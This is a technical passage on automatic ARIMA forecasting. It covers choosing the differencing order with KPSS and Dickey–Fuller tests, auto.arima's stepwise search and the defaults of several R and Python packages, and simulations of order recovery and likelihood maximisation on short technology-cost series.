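### Why AIC cannot compare different values of d

AIC cannot also be used to choose d, because each round of differencing changes the data behind the likelihood and removes an observation. For the six costs, the AIC is −16.8 with d = 1 and a drift, and −14.7 with d = 2 and no constant, so one difference seems better. Multiplying the log costs by 100, so that the changes read roughly as percentages, raises the AIC to 29.3 with d = 1 and 22.1 with d = 2. Two differences now seem better, although only the units have changed. The ranking reverses because the rescaling adds 9.21 to the AIC for every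 observation, and the first model has five observations while the second has four.

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008), the paper that introduced auto.arima, describes a way to choose the number of differences with AIC. The "diffuse prior" approach assumes that the values before the start of the series have mean zero and a very large variance, which makes it possible to compute a likelihood for the undifferenced series. R's arima function uses this approach. However, Hyndman and Khandakar found that minimizing AIC this way tends to choose too many differences, so they used unit-root tests instead.

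### The KPSS test

They chose the KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992. It treats a series as the sum of a fixed level or trend line, a random walk, and stationary noise. The null hypothesis, which is kept unless the data contradict it, is that the random walk has no variance, so the series is stationary around its level or trend line.

The program first fits a mean (in the level version) or a straight line (in the trend version) and takes the residuals eₜ. It then keeps a running sum of them, Sₜ = e₁ + … + eₜ. A stationary series crosses its mean often, so the residuals cancel and the sum stays small. A random walk can spend years on one side, and the sum grows. For a series of T observations the test statistic is

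(ΣSₜ² / T²) / s²

where s² is an estimate of the long-run variance of the noise:

s² = (1/T) [Σeₜ² + 2 Σₛ (1 − s/(l + 1)) Σₜ eₜeₜ₋ₛ]

with s running from 1 to l. The second term is there because autocorrelated noise also makes the running sum grow, even when the series is stationary. The user has to choose l, the number of lags.

At the 5 per cent significance level, the critical value is 0.463 for the level version and 0.146 for the trend version. If the statistic is larger, the program differences the series and repeats the test, stopping at the first result that is not significant. By default, R's ndiffs function uses the level version, the 5 per cent significance level and at most two differences, according to its help page by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild.

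Six observations are far too few for a serious test, but they are enough to follow the arithmetic. The level version gives these statistics:

| Series | No lags | One lag |
|---|---|---|
| Log costs | 0.605 | 0.407 |
| Yearly changes | 0.461 | 0.366 |

Without lags, the test gives d = 1, because it rejects stationarity for the log costs and narrowly fails to reject it for their changes. With one lag, it gives d = 0, because it does not reject stationarity for the log costs, even though they fell every year.

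The problem remains with 15 observations. If the log costs lie exactly on a sloping line, the statistic is 0.61 with two lags but 0.44 with four, so the level version with four lags does not reject stationarity around a constant mean, even though the series is a perfect trend. This happens because a steady trend inflates s² as well as the running sum, and adding lags inflates s² further.

With few lags or a longer series, the level version usually rejects stationarity for any strong trend, whether the costs follow a fixed line or a random walk. Getting d = 1 from the default settings is therefore no evidence that the costs have a unit root, because only the trend version tests for one.

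### Tests that assume a unit root

The Dickey–Fuller test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the series has a unit root. It regresses each change on the previous value:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + γyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here γ equals φ − 1, where φ is the autoregressive coefficient, so a unit root means γ = 0. If the series is stationary, γ is negative, because high values tend to precede falls. The test divides the estimate of γ by its standard error and rejects the unit root if the ratio is below a critical value, which does not come from ordinary t tables. With 25 observations, the 5 per cent critical value is about −3.0, or −3.6 if the regression also includes a time trend.

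The augmented version, ADF, adds past changes to the regression to absorb autocorrelation. Arltová and Fedorová (2016) explain in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length* that too few lags leave autocorrelation in the errors and too many reduce the test's ability to detect stationarity. A common rule sets the maximum number of lags at 12(T/100)^¼. For 15 observations, that permits seven lags, leaving seven usable years to estimate nine coefficients. The Phillips–Perron test keeps the simple regression and corrects the ratio for autocorrelation afterwards, but the correction relies on theory for long series.

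For the six log costs, the Dickey–Fuller estimate of γ is positive, so the test does not reject a unit root. For the yearly changes, the ratio is −0.7, well above −3, so the test does not reject a unit root there either. A program using this test would therefore difference the series twice, the maximum allowed. The same six costs have now led to d = 0, 1 and 2, with forecasts ten years ahead of 80, 22 and 15 dollars, respectively.

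Hyndsight's *Unit root tests and ARIMA models* (2014) answers a reader whose series needed no differences according to KPSS and two according to ADF. The resulting models were ARIMA(1,0,0) and ARIMA(1,2,1). The reply explains that KPSS leads to differencing only when there is enough evidence against stationarity, while the other two tests lead to differencing unless there is enough evidence against a unit root. A short series seldom provides enough evidence to reject either null hypothesis, so the result usually depends on which one the test uses.

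In an early version of the KPSS paper, *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt suggested that economists often failed to reject a unit root simply because most economic series were not very informative.

### How the tests perform on 20 to 50 observations

A test's size is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, which should match the chosen significance level. Its power is how often it rejects a false null hypothesis.

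Jönsson (2006), in *Testing Stationarity in Small and Medium-Sized Samples when Disturbances are Serially Correlated*, simulated the KPSS test 5,000 times for each setting, at the 10 per cent level. The table below shows the percentage of series in which the test rejected stationarity. The stationary series are independent noise around a level or a line. The others also contain a random walk whose shocks are as large as the noise. Jönsson set the number of lags at k(T/100)^¼, rounded down, where T is the number of observations. At 20 observations, k = 4 therefore means two lags and k = 12 means eight.

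| Observations | Level, k = 4: size | Power | Trend, k = 4: size | Power | Trend, k = 12: size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 59.9 | 13.6 | 44.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 | 59.0 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 63.2 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 77.8 | 10.8 | 73.3 | 26.2 | 48.3 |

With few lags, the level version works tolerably well, though at 20 observations it misses 40% of unit roots. The trend version misses more than half. With many lags, the trend version is useless on short series. At 20 observations it rejected stationarity every time, and at 30 it rejected stationarity more often for stationary series than for non-stationary ones.

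These are the easy cases, because the noise is independent. When Jönsson gave the noise an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 in series of 20 observations, the trend version with k = 4 rejected stationarity in 43.4 per cent of the stationary series and 48.3 per cent of those with a unit root. These rates are so close that the test result barely helps to tell the two kinds of series apart.

The problem arises partly because the standard critical values come from large-sample theory. Kagalwala notes that the KPSS test available in Stata used them whatever the length of the series. Jönsson calculated replacements for each length and number of lags, which bring the size for independent noise back to about 10 per cent. The replacements also reduce the test's power, and the trend version still rejects too rarely to be useful at 20 observations with k = 8 or 12. The simulations don't cover series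 shorter than 20 observations, and Jönsson urges caution with these, which include many technology series.

Tests with a unit root as the null hypothesis are no better at this length. Arltová and Fedorová simulated 3,000 stationary AR(1) series for each coefficient from 0.01 to 0.99 and tested them at the 5 per cent level. At 25 observations, the ADF test correctly rejected the unit root for at most about 70 per cent of the series, and it reached that rate only when the coefficient was below 0.15. Its power was below 50 per cent for coefficients above 0.3. The Phillips–Perron test did somewhat better, with power above 80 per cent for coefficients below 0.2. At 50 observations, both tests nearly always rejected the unit root for coefficients below 0.2, but their power fell quickly above 0.4. None of these series had a trend, and including a trend term in the test reduces power further.

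Farmer and Lafond thought most of their cost series were much too short for unit-root tests to be effective, so they judged the unit-root assumption by its forecasts instead.

### Too many differences or too few

Hyndman and Khandakar prefer as few differences as possible, arguing that over-differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. For the harm to forecasts, they cite Smith and Yadav (1994), who studied the effect of taking a full difference of a series that is only fractionally integrated. Shocks to such a series fade much more slowly than in an ordinary autoregression, so it is easy to mistake the series for one with a unit root. *Stationary persistent time series misspecified as nonstationary arima* also finds a serious increase in forecast errors when the analyst differences a stationary series of this type.

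For technology costs, the more damaging error is an unnecessary second difference. For a random walk with drift, observed for 15 years and with a shock variance of 1, the ARIMA(0,1,0) forecast with drift has a mean squared error of 17 ten years ahead. The error for ARIMA(0,2,0) is 110, because it projects the latest change instead of the average change and so multiplies the latest shock by ten. ARIMA(0,2,0) also overestimates the shock variance by a factor of two, because each second difference contains two shocks. Its estimated forecast error variance is therefore 770, which makes its intervals more than twice as wide as its actual errors justify.

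A moving-average term can cancel an unnecessary second difference. When θ = −1, an ARIMA(0,2,1) reduces to a random walk with drift. But software keeps θ away from −1, and it has only 13 second differences for detecting that the term is needed.

Hendry (1997), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, argues that differencing protects forecasts when the level or trend of a series shifts. Suppose a new manufacturing process cuts the cost of a battery by 30 per cent in one year, after which the old rate of decline resumes. Forecasts from the old trend line will be too high every year from then on. The random walk with drift misses the drop in the year it happens, then forecasts from the new cost.

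A second difference gives similar protection against a change of slope. Suppose log cost fell by 0.10 a year for 11 years and has been flat, apart from noise, for the last three. The average drift is still −0.079, so after ten more flat years the ARIMA(0,1,0) forecast of log cost will be too low by 0.79 on average, which corresponds to less than half the true cost. ARIMA(0,2,0) has no such bias, but in this example it has the smaller average squared error only if the new slope lasts and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation below about 8 per cent. Three years of data are too few to show whether the slope will last. An adoption share whose yearly gains are still rising poses the same problem, and programs sometimes difference such series twice.

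Diebold and Kilian compared using no difference with using one by forecast accuracy, which is what matters here. They simulated trending series of 25 to 1,000 observations, 20,000 times for each setting, with an AR(1) coefficient ρ between 0.5 and 1. One method always fitted an AR(1) around a trend line, another always used a random walk with drift, and a third chose between them with a Dickey–Fuller test. In small samples with ρ at 0.9 or more, differencing usually gave better forecasts, even when ρ was below 1 and the trend-line model was therefore correct. Least squares underestimates a high ρ in short series, and occasionally it produces an estimate above 1, which makes the forecast grow without bound. Diebold and Kilian describe differencing as insurance against both problems. With ρ = 0.5, the trend-line model gave better forecasts at every series length.

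Using a unit-root test to decide whether to difference was almost never worse than always differencing, and the paper recommends it for series of up to 70 annual observations. In the shortest series with high ρ, the test rarely rejected a unit root, so the recommendation mostly amounts to differencing once.

Diebold and Kilian's advice seems to contradict Hyndman and Khandakar's preference for a test that assumes stationarity, and Hyndsight reports that KPSS led to better forecasts than ADF or Phillips–Perron on the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. But Diebold and Kilian never considered a second difference, and their undifferenced model had a trend line, which auto.arima's lacks. For a short, steadily trending series, it is safer to assume a unit root when deciding on the first difference, because without that difference auto.arima's forecast returns to the mean. It is safer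 to assume stationarity when deciding on the second, because a test that assumes a unit root will call for another difference merely because there is too little data to reject one.

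## How automatic ARIMA software searches

Once d is fixed, a program fits candidate models with different p and q, scores each with an information criterion and keeps the one with the lowest score. Programs differ mainly in which candidates they fit.

Edward Hannan and Jorma Rissanen published an early method in 1982. It first fits a long autoregression and uses the residuals as estimates of the shocks. Each ARMA(p,q) model then becomes an ordinary regression of the series on its own past values and past estimated shocks, so comparing many orders is quick. However, the first step uses up data, and an autoregression of order 4 fitted to 14 yearly changes leaves only ten residuals. Gómez extended the method to seasonal series in 1998, and Gómez and Maravall built it into the programs TRAMO and SEATS, which search for the model with the lowest BIC. The commercial packages Forecast Pro and Autobox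 also choose orders automatically, but Hyndman and Khandakar note that the packages' algorithms are not public.

### The Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm

Hyndman and Khandakar designed auto.arima for businesses that forecast a thousand or more product lines every month, so it had to be fast. With seasonal data, even modest limits on the orders give 480 possible models. Their algorithm fits only a small part of the possible models, moving step by step from one model to a similar one. For non-seasonal data it works as follows:

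1. Apply the KPSS test repeatedly, differencing after each significant result, to fix d.
2. Fit ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1), with a constant if d is 0 or 1 and without one if d is 2. The model with the lowest AIC becomes the current model.
3. Fit variations on the current model, in which p, q or both change by one, or the constant is added or removed.
4. Whenever a variation has a lower AIC, make it the current model and go back to step 3.
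5. Stop when no variation has a lower AIC.

The program limits p and q to at most 5 each. It also rejects any model that causes an error during fitting, because a model that is hard to fit is probably not a good one for the data. The search always returns a model, because ARIMA(0,d,0) has no coefficients that could make the program reject it.

The program also rejects models that are nearly non-stationary or non-invertible. It writes the autoregressive coefficients as a polynomial, 1 − φ₁z − φ₂z² and so on, and finds the roots, the values of z at which the polynomial equals zero. It does the same for the moving-average coefficients. If any root is smaller than 1.001 in absolute value, it rejects the model. An AR(1) has the single root 1/φ, so the rule excludes any φ between 0.999 and 1.

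The current program differs from the 2008 description in several ways that affect short series. According to *R/newarima2.R*, the source file for auto.arima in the March 2026 release, the default criterion is now AICc, calculated from the number of observations left after differencing. The smallest permitted root is now 1.01, which limits the coefficient of an AR(1) or MA(1) to about 0.99 in absolute value. When d is 0 or 1, the search also tries a fifth starting model, ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant. Neither p nor q may exceed a third of the series length, which lowers the limit of 5 only when there are fewer than 15 observations. With fewer than ten observations, the search starts from ARIMA(1,d,1) instead of ARIMA(2,d,2).

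If the program has differenced a series once too often, an ARIMA(0,2,1) model would undo the second difference. But the root rule excludes that model if the estimate of θ is below −0.99, and the program may then choose ARIMA(0,2,0).

### A search on 55 years of electricity generation

Hyndman and Khandakar applied auto.arima to annual US net electricity generation from 1949 to 2003, in billions of kilowatt-hours. The program chose ARIMA(2,1,2) with a drift of 66.2 a year. This model has a log-likelihood of −283.34 and an AICc of 580.46.

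The program first fits ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift. This was also the final choice, so no later model had a lower AICc and the search never moved away from it. The whole search can therefore be reconstructed from the source code. The table lists the models in the order in which the current program fits them. The last column gives the log-likelihood each model needed for a lower AICc than the first, calculated from the AICc formula with 54 yearly changes.

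| Fit | Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1,2) with drift | 6 | reached −283.34 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) with drift | 2 | −288.11 |
| 3 | (1,1,0) with drift | 3 | −286.99 |
| 4 | (0,1,1) with drift | 3 | −286.99 |
| 5 | (0,1,0) without drift | 1 | −289.19 |
| 6 | (1,1,2) with drift | 5 | −284.61 |
| 7 | (2,1,1) with drift | 5 | −284.61 |
| 8 | (3,1,2) with drift | 7 | −282.01 |
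| 9 | (2,1,3) with drift | 7 | −282.01 |
| 10 | (1,1,1) with drift | 4 | −285.82 |
| 11 | (1,1,3) with drift | 6 | −283.34 |
| 12 | (3,1,1) with drift | 6 | −283.34 |
| 13 | (3,1,3) with drift | 8 | −280.63 |
| 14 | (2,1,2) without drift | 5 | −284.61 |

Each of the 13 other models either did not improve on the figure in the last column or broke one of the rejection rules. The search then stopped, having fitted 14 of the 72 models possible with p and q each from 0 to 5, with or without drift. The program did not fit models such as ARIMA(0,1,3), which may have had a lower AICc.

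The four extra coefficients mainly affect the first few years of the forecast. It rises by only 1 billion kilowatt-hours between 2004 and 2005, then by 127 the next year and 15 the year after. These swings shrink, and the yearly increase approaches the drift, which is the long-run average of 66. Generation in 2003 was about 3,848 billion kilowatt-hours, so the drift alone would give 4,510 for 2013. The ARIMA(2,1,2) forecast is 4,529, less than half a per cent higher. Exponential smoothing with a trend, which Hyndman and Khandakar apply to the same data, gives 4,371 because it projects a recent slope of 52 a year instead of the long-run average.

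### The same search on 15 years

On a short series the search usually goes differently, because ARIMA(2,1,2) is unlikely to score best. The next table uses the approximation from the section on the criteria to show how much the model's four extra terms must reduce the estimated shock variance for it to score better than the random walk with drift.

| Years of data | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
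| 15 | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| 20 | 34% | 53% | 46% |
| 30 | 24% | 32% | 37% |
| 55 | 14% | 16% | 26% |

Under AICc, the search on a 15-year series therefore usually continues from one of the simpler starting models. If the random walk with drift is the best of the five, the only new variation to fit is ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. Orders cannot fall below zero, and the program has already fitted ARIMA(1,1,0) and ARIMA(0,1,1), both with drift, and the random walk without drift. If ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift is no better, the search ends after six models.

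Such a search can miss ARIMA(2,1,0) when yearly changes are related to those two years earlier but not to those of the previous year. ARIMA(2,1,0) may then be the best model, but the program never tries it because ARIMA(1,1,0) is no improvement on the random walk. For AICc to prefer ARIMA(2,1,0), the second coefficient has to be at least about 0.64 in absolute value with 15 years of data, or 0.41 with 30. The threshold is high at 15 years, so the omission should matter more often for longer technology series.

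The code has another gap for series with little or no trend. If the random walk without drift is the best starting model, the program records it as the best so far but still includes a constant in the next variation. The only new candidate is again ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. Unless that model scores better, the program never tries ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift, which is simple exponential smoothing and an obvious candidate for a cost that has stopped falling.

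The order in which the program tries the variations can also affect the result, because the program moves to the first one that improves the score without checking whether another would improve it more. It tries a lower p first, then a lower q, then higher orders, so it tends to move to a simpler model when several variations would improve the score.

### Defaults in five packages

Four of the five packages compared here use versions of the Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm. These are forecast, which contains auto.arima, and its newer relative fable in R, and pmdarima and statsforecast in Python. The fifth, the commercial package Minitab, has no stepwise search. The defaults for forecast come from R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*, and those for fable from the reference page for its ARIMA function. Nixtla's *module statsforecast.arima* lists the defaults for statsforecast,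 and Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model* describes Minitab's procedure. For pmdarima, the table follows aeon's *AutoARIMA*, which documents a wrapper around that package.

| Setting | forecast | fable | pmdarima (aeon) | statsforecast | Minitab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | AICc | AICc | AIC | AICc | AICc |
| Choice of d | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS | KPSS | user sets it |
| Search | stepwise | stepwise | stepwise | stepwise | all combinations |
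| Approximate likelihood | above 150 observations | above 150 observations | none listed | optional, no length listed | none listed |
| Limit on p + q | 5, full search only | 6 | 5, full search only | 5, full search only | 9 with a constant, 10 without |
| Drift when d = 1 | criterion decides | criterion decides | included | criterion decides | optional |
| Log or Box–Cox | off | user writes it in the formula | separate step | off | optional |

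GAUSS, another commercial package, searches more like the R and Python packages than like Minitab. Its maker, Aptech, says it uses the Hyndman–Khandakar search with KPSS and AICc and typically fits 15 to 30 models.

Minitab's full search fits ARIMA(0,d,0) only when d is 1, so a user who sets d to 2 always gets at least one autoregressive or moving-average term. If Minitab cannot estimate a model with a constant, it tries again without one. For a falling cost with d = 1, dropping the constant would replace a forecast that keeps falling with one that eventually levels off.

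Several of the defaults have no effect on annual technology series. By default, forecast and fable approximate the likelihood only for series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12, and no annual technology series comes close to either. The approximation, called conditional sum of squares, assumes that the shocks before the start of the data were zero and minimizes the sum of the squared shocks that follow, much like the hand calculation for six costs. The stepwise search in forecast stops after 94 models, but a non-seasonal series with d fixed can't reach that limit because it has at most 72.

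### Defaults that matter for 15 to 30 observations

None of these packages takes logarithms unless the user requests it. The six invented costs from earlier fell by an average of 7.83 dollars a year, so a random walk with drift fitted to the dollar figures forecasts about minus 18 dollars after ten years. The same model fitted to the logs forecasts 22 dollars. In the forecast package, setting the argument lambda to 0 makes the program take logs before it tests for d and convert the forecasts back afterwards. Setting lambda to "auto" makes it choose a Box–Cox transformation, a family that includes the logarithm (lambda = 0) and the unchanged series (lambda = 1, apart from a constant shift). With 15 points this adds another uncertain choice, and setting lambda to 0 is simpler for a cost that falls by a percentage each year.

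The packages also convert logged forecasts back to the original scale differently, so the same model fitted to the same costs can give different point forecasts. By default, forecast and statsforecast return the median, while fable gives the mean as its point forecast, according to its changelog on R-universe. If the yearly shocks to log cost have a standard deviation of 0.15 and log cost follows a random walk, the mean ten years ahead is about 12 per cent higher than the median.

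Dropping the drift can change a long forecast more than any choice of p and q. The forecast, fable and statsforecast packages use the information criterion to decide whether to keep it. For a random walk fitted to 15 years of data, AICc keeps the drift only if the size of the average yearly change is at least 0.47 times the standard deviation of the changes. For a drift of −0.10 a year in log cost, the standard deviation can therefore be at most about 0.21 with 15 years of data and about 0.35 with 30. If a technology's cost falls by about 10 per cent a year but with large yearly swings, the software can produce a flat forecast from a short series and a falling one from a longer series.

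In forecast, setting allowdrift to FALSE excludes models with drift, but no option requires drift. A forecaster with good reason to expect a continued decline can fit the random walk with drift directly and compare the two forecasts. In fable, writing a 1 in the model formula keeps the constant in every candidate. For this constant, forecast prints the drift and fable prints c, so the electricity model's drift of 66.2 would appear in fable as a constant of about 181.

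Version 1.7.0 of pmdarima changed the intercept default from always including one to "auto", which lets the stepwise search remove it in certain cases of differencing, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pmdarima*. The aeon wrapper still lists the intercept as included. With d = 2, an intercept would make the long-run forecast a quadratic curve, so anyone who gets d = 2 from the wrapper should check whether the fitted model has one.

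The aeon wrapper uses AIC by default, which makes it more likely to choose large models on short series than the other packages, which use AICc. With 15 years of data, ARIMA(2,1,2) must reduce the estimated shock variance by 44 per cent to be chosen over the random walk with drift under AIC, but by 74 per cent under AICc. Changing one argument to "aicc" removes the difference. Versions of pmdarima before 1.5.0 had a bug in AICc itself that counted the constant twice. With 14 changes, the bug raises the penalty for adding one term to the random walk with drift from 3.31 to 4.04.

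pmdarima can also hold back the last few observations and choose the model that forecasts them best. With 15 years of data, holding back three would leave 12 for fitting and three errors for the comparison. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer a penalized likelihood because there are often too few such errors to draw reliable conclusions.

**The test for d.** The four packages that choose d automatically all use the KPSS test by default, and forecast and pmdarima also offer the Dickey–Fuller and Phillips–Perron tests. For a short trending series, the previous section's advice was to assume a unit root when deciding whether to difference once, and stationarity when deciding whether to difference again. No single test setting does both. Unless there is strong evidence that the slope has changed, a user can instead set d to 1 and let the program choose only p and q. Minitab users have to set d themselves.

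**Stepwise or full search.** R Documentation recommends turning off both the stepwise search and the approximation when analysing a single series, if time allows. The defaults are meant for fitting many series quickly. On an annual technology series, turning off the approximation changes nothing, so only stepwise = FALSE is needed. With d = 1 and at least 15 observations, the program then fits 42 models, covering every combination with p + q up to 5, with and without drift. This takes little time on a short series. It also closes both gaps described above, since ARIMA(2,1,0) and ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift are among the 42.

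The case for a full search is that the program should find the model that its criterion ranks first. *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, a chapter in an online textbook, warns that a stepwise search may miss the model with the lowest AICc. The drawback of a full search is that every extra candidate is another chance to select a model because it fits noise. The aeon page describes the stepwise search as less likely to over-fit for this reason. Hyndman speculated in a 2001 discussion of forecasting competition results that the large number of ARIMA models harms forecasts by adding uncertainty about which to use.

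With AICc and 15 years of data, the risk from a full search is limited, because the penalty already makes it hard for large models to win. Adding two terms to the random walk with drift costs 7.35, and adding three costs 12.4. In practice, the extra candidates with a realistic chance are mainly models with two terms, such as ARIMA(2,1,0) and ARIMA(0,1,2). With AIC the same two and three terms cost only 4 and 6, so combining a full search with AIC is riskier. For a single technology series in R, a reasonable call is

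auto.arima(cost, d = 1, lambda = 0, stepwise = FALSE, trace = TRUE)

The last argument prints every model with its AICc. If the AICc of the random walk with drift is within a point or two of the lowest, the data give little reason to prefer the more complicated model, and the theory above somewhat favors the random walk.

### Changes between versions

The changelog for the forecast package describes no change to how auto.arima chooses orders in the three releases of early 2026 (9.0.0, 9.0.1 and 9.0.2). Version 9.0.0, released on 11 January, added a function that fits a random walk as a separate model, which makes it easier to compare with the automatic choice. The development version extends parallel processing for the full search to Windows. It also corrects the printed AICc and BIC, which had differed slightly from the stored values for series with missing values in the middle, such as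 technology series with missing years.

O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang (2026, *fable*) published the latest version of fable, 0.5.0, on 23 January. According to tidyverts' *Releases*, it improves the handling of series that become constant after differencing. Logged costs become constant in this way if someone has filled the gaps between a few real observations by assuming a steady percentage fall. The new version also calculates the roots of fitted models more robustly, which may matter for models close to the rejection limit. PyPI's *pmdarima* page lists version 2.1.0 of that package, with builds for Python 3.10 to 3.13.

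Some older changes affected the choice of orders more directly. According to its changelog, the forecast package tightened its rule on near-unit roots in 2015, switched to another package's unit-root tests in 2018, and improved its stepwise search in 2019. In July 2012, a bug in version 3.23 made auto.arima return ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time, until a corrected version appeared five days later. Anyone reproducing an automatic ARIMA forecast therefore needs the package version as well as the data and settings.

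## Simulations of how often the right order is found

A simulation can measure how often a program finds the right order in a series of a given length. The researcher chooses a process, such as an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5, generates many artificial series from it, runs the program on each one, and counts how often it returns the correct order. Researchers can't do this with real battery costs because they don't know what process produced them, and the costs may not even have a true order. Fenga (2017), in *Bootstrap Order Determination for ARMA Models*, argues that real data come from complex, possibly infinite-dimensional structures that any ARMA model can only approximate.

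Recovery rates therefore apply to favourable conditions, in which one of the candidate models is usually exactly right. They also depend heavily on the coefficients the researcher chooses, because a process with small coefficients looks much like white noise.

### A test of auto.arima on 20 to 10,240 observations

In freerangestats.info's *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015), Peter Ellis tested auto.arima with AICc and a full search. The test used four stationary processes and ten series lengths, with 500 series for each combination. These are the results for an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5:

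| Observations | AR(1) recovered |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 35% |
| 80 | 39% |
| 160 | 31% |
| 320 | 30% |
| 640 | 35% |
| 1,280 | 37% |
| 2,560 | 37% |
| 5,120 | 36% |
| 10,240 | 41% |

The program's second most common choice, after the AR(1), was an ARMA(3,2), which has four more coefficients. When the true process was an ARMA(3,3), the program did not find the right order in any of the 5,000 series. Ellis concluded that users should not pay much attention to the order of a fitted model, although such models often forecast well. That advice is sound, but flaws in the simulation design make some of the rates hard to interpret.

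The ARMA(3,3) result is an artefact of the full search's default limit of 5 on p + q, which meant the program never fitted the right model. RDocumentation's *auto.arima* also lists this limit for older releases. Consistent with this explanation, none of the models the program selected has more than five autoregressive and moving-average terms. A stepwise search could have reached ARMA(3,3).

The recovery rate for the AR(1) may have fallen after 80 observations because of an approximation. According to RDocumentation, auto.arima at the time approximated the likelihood for series of more than 100 observations, so it compared candidates by exact likelihoods up to length 80 and by approximate ones from length 160. The fall from 39 to 31 per cent is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. Rerunning the longer series without the approximation would settle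 the question, but Ellis did not do this.

The scoring also has problems, because the code compares only the names of the fitted coefficients. The simulated series had a mean of zero, so an AR(1) with an estimated mean counted as wrong. The program chose that model 278 times, and counting it as correct would raise the overall recovery rate from 35 to 41 per cent. But the code also ignores d, so an ARIMA(1,1,0) without drift counted as a correct AR(1). It is not clear how often this happened, but unnecessary differencing was fairly common. At least 442 of the 5,000 models selected for the ARMA(3,3) series have a drift, which auto.arima includes only when d = 1, so the program differenced at least 8.8 per cent of these stationary series.

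Even with the longest series, auto.arima found the right order 41 per cent of the time, far below the limit of about 71 per cent that theory gives when AIC is used to choose among autoregressions of many orders. This is partly because auto.arima also selected d, the moving-average terms and whether to include a mean, so there were many more wrong models it could select.

### Terms that nearly cancel

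Ellis also tested an ARMA(2,2) and reported a success rate close to zero even for long series. In this case the right model was among the candidates, but its autoregressive and moving-average parts nearly cancel.

An example from Wheeler and Ionides (2025), in *Revisiting inference for ARMA models*, shows exact cancellation. The first process below is an ARMA(1,1) and the second an ARMA(2,2):

xₜ = ⅓xₜ₋₁ + εₜ + ⅔εₜ₋₁

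xₜ = ⅚xₜ₋₁ − ⅙xₜ₋₂ + εₜ + ⅙εₜ₋₁ − ⅓εₜ₋₂

Suppose a single shock of 1 hits each process. In the first, its effect is 1 in the same year, ⅓ + ⅔ = 1 in the next, then ⅓, then 1/9. In the second, its effect is 1, then ⅚ + ⅙ = 1, then ⅚ − ⅙ − ⅓ = ⅓, then 1/9. The effects are also equal in every later year, so the two equations describe the same process. They match because the ARMA(2,2) has autoregressive polynomial (1 − z/3)(1 − z/2) and moving-average polynomial (1 + 2z/3)(1 − z/2), and the shared factor (1 − z/2) cancels. No amount of data can distinguish the two models, and every information criterion selects the smaller one.

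In Ellis's ARMA(2,2), the autoregressive coefficients are 0.5 and −0.2, and the moving-average coefficients are −0.3 and 0.2. The inverted roots (one divided by each root) are 0.25 ± 0.37i for the autoregressive part and 0.15 ± 0.42i for the moving-average part. The two parts would cancel exactly if these were equal, and they are only 0.11 apart. A shock of 1 has effects of 0.2, 0.1, 0.01 and −0.015 in the next four periods, so the series is almost white noise. Knowing all four coefficients would reduce the mean squared error one step ahead by less than 5 per cent compared with always forecasting the mean.

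An MA(2) with coefficients 0.2 and 0.1 reproduces the first two effects exactly and misses only the tiny later ones. Its mean squared error is about 0.04 per cent higher than that of the true model. The two extra terms of the ARMA(2,2) raise the AIC penalty by 4, and such a small improvement in fit needs about 9,000 observations to outweigh that. Only the longest series in the test had that many. Choosing a smaller model was therefore usually the right decision for forecasting, though it counted as a failure.

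### When the software misses the maximum likelihood

Near-cancellation also makes the likelihood harder to maximize, which can distort the comparison between orders. In the published version of Wheeler and Ionides's simulation of 36,000 series, described earlier, R's standard routine missed the highest likelihood in at least 23.4 per cent of the series, and in 61.9 per cent of those with 50 observations and p = q = 3. Both figures are higher than in the 2024 preprint because the published version adds a second search method, and each method finds some peaks that the other misses.

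These tests gave the software the correct order. In another simulation, Wheeler and Ionides calculated the AIC of all 16 models with p and q from 0 to 3, as a user choosing the order would. In 45.6 per cent of these AIC tables, at least one model had a lower likelihood than a smaller model it contains, which is impossible when the likelihoods are maximised correctly.

The typical shortfall is small, but it can change which model has the lowest AIC when the leading candidates are close. In the first simulation, the median improvement from a better search was 0.66 units of log-likelihood, or 1.3 on the AIC scale, where each extra term adds a penalty of 2. A quarter of the improvements were above 1.47 units, or 2.9 on the AIC scale.

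The remedy is to start the search from many different points. The software first runs the standard routine, then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw random inverted roots for the autoregressive and moving-average polynomials, with sizes between 0.05 and 0.95, so that the starting model is stationary and invertible.
2. Draw again if an autoregressive root and a moving-average root are less than 0.01 apart, because they would nearly cancel.
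3. Convert the roots into coefficients and climb to the nearest peak of the likelihood.
4. Keep the best result so far, and stop after a set number of starts in a row without improvement.

The second method draws partial autocorrelations instead of roots. Drawing the coefficients directly would be simpler, but many combinations give non-stationary models. In the preprint, Wheeler and Ionides found that 22.6 per cent of AR(3) models with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 were invalid starting points.

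The search always runs the standard routine first, so its final likelihood can never be lower than that routine's. For a series of 50 observations, it takes about 0.3 seconds on average, against 0.03 seconds for the standard routine. The method is available in the R package arima2, and CRAN (2026), the main archive of R packages, lists version 3.4.4, dated 7 July. Python's statsmodels has the same weakness as R. In 97 of 100 series on which R's routine had failed, Wheeler and Ionides's method found a higher likelihood than statsmodels.

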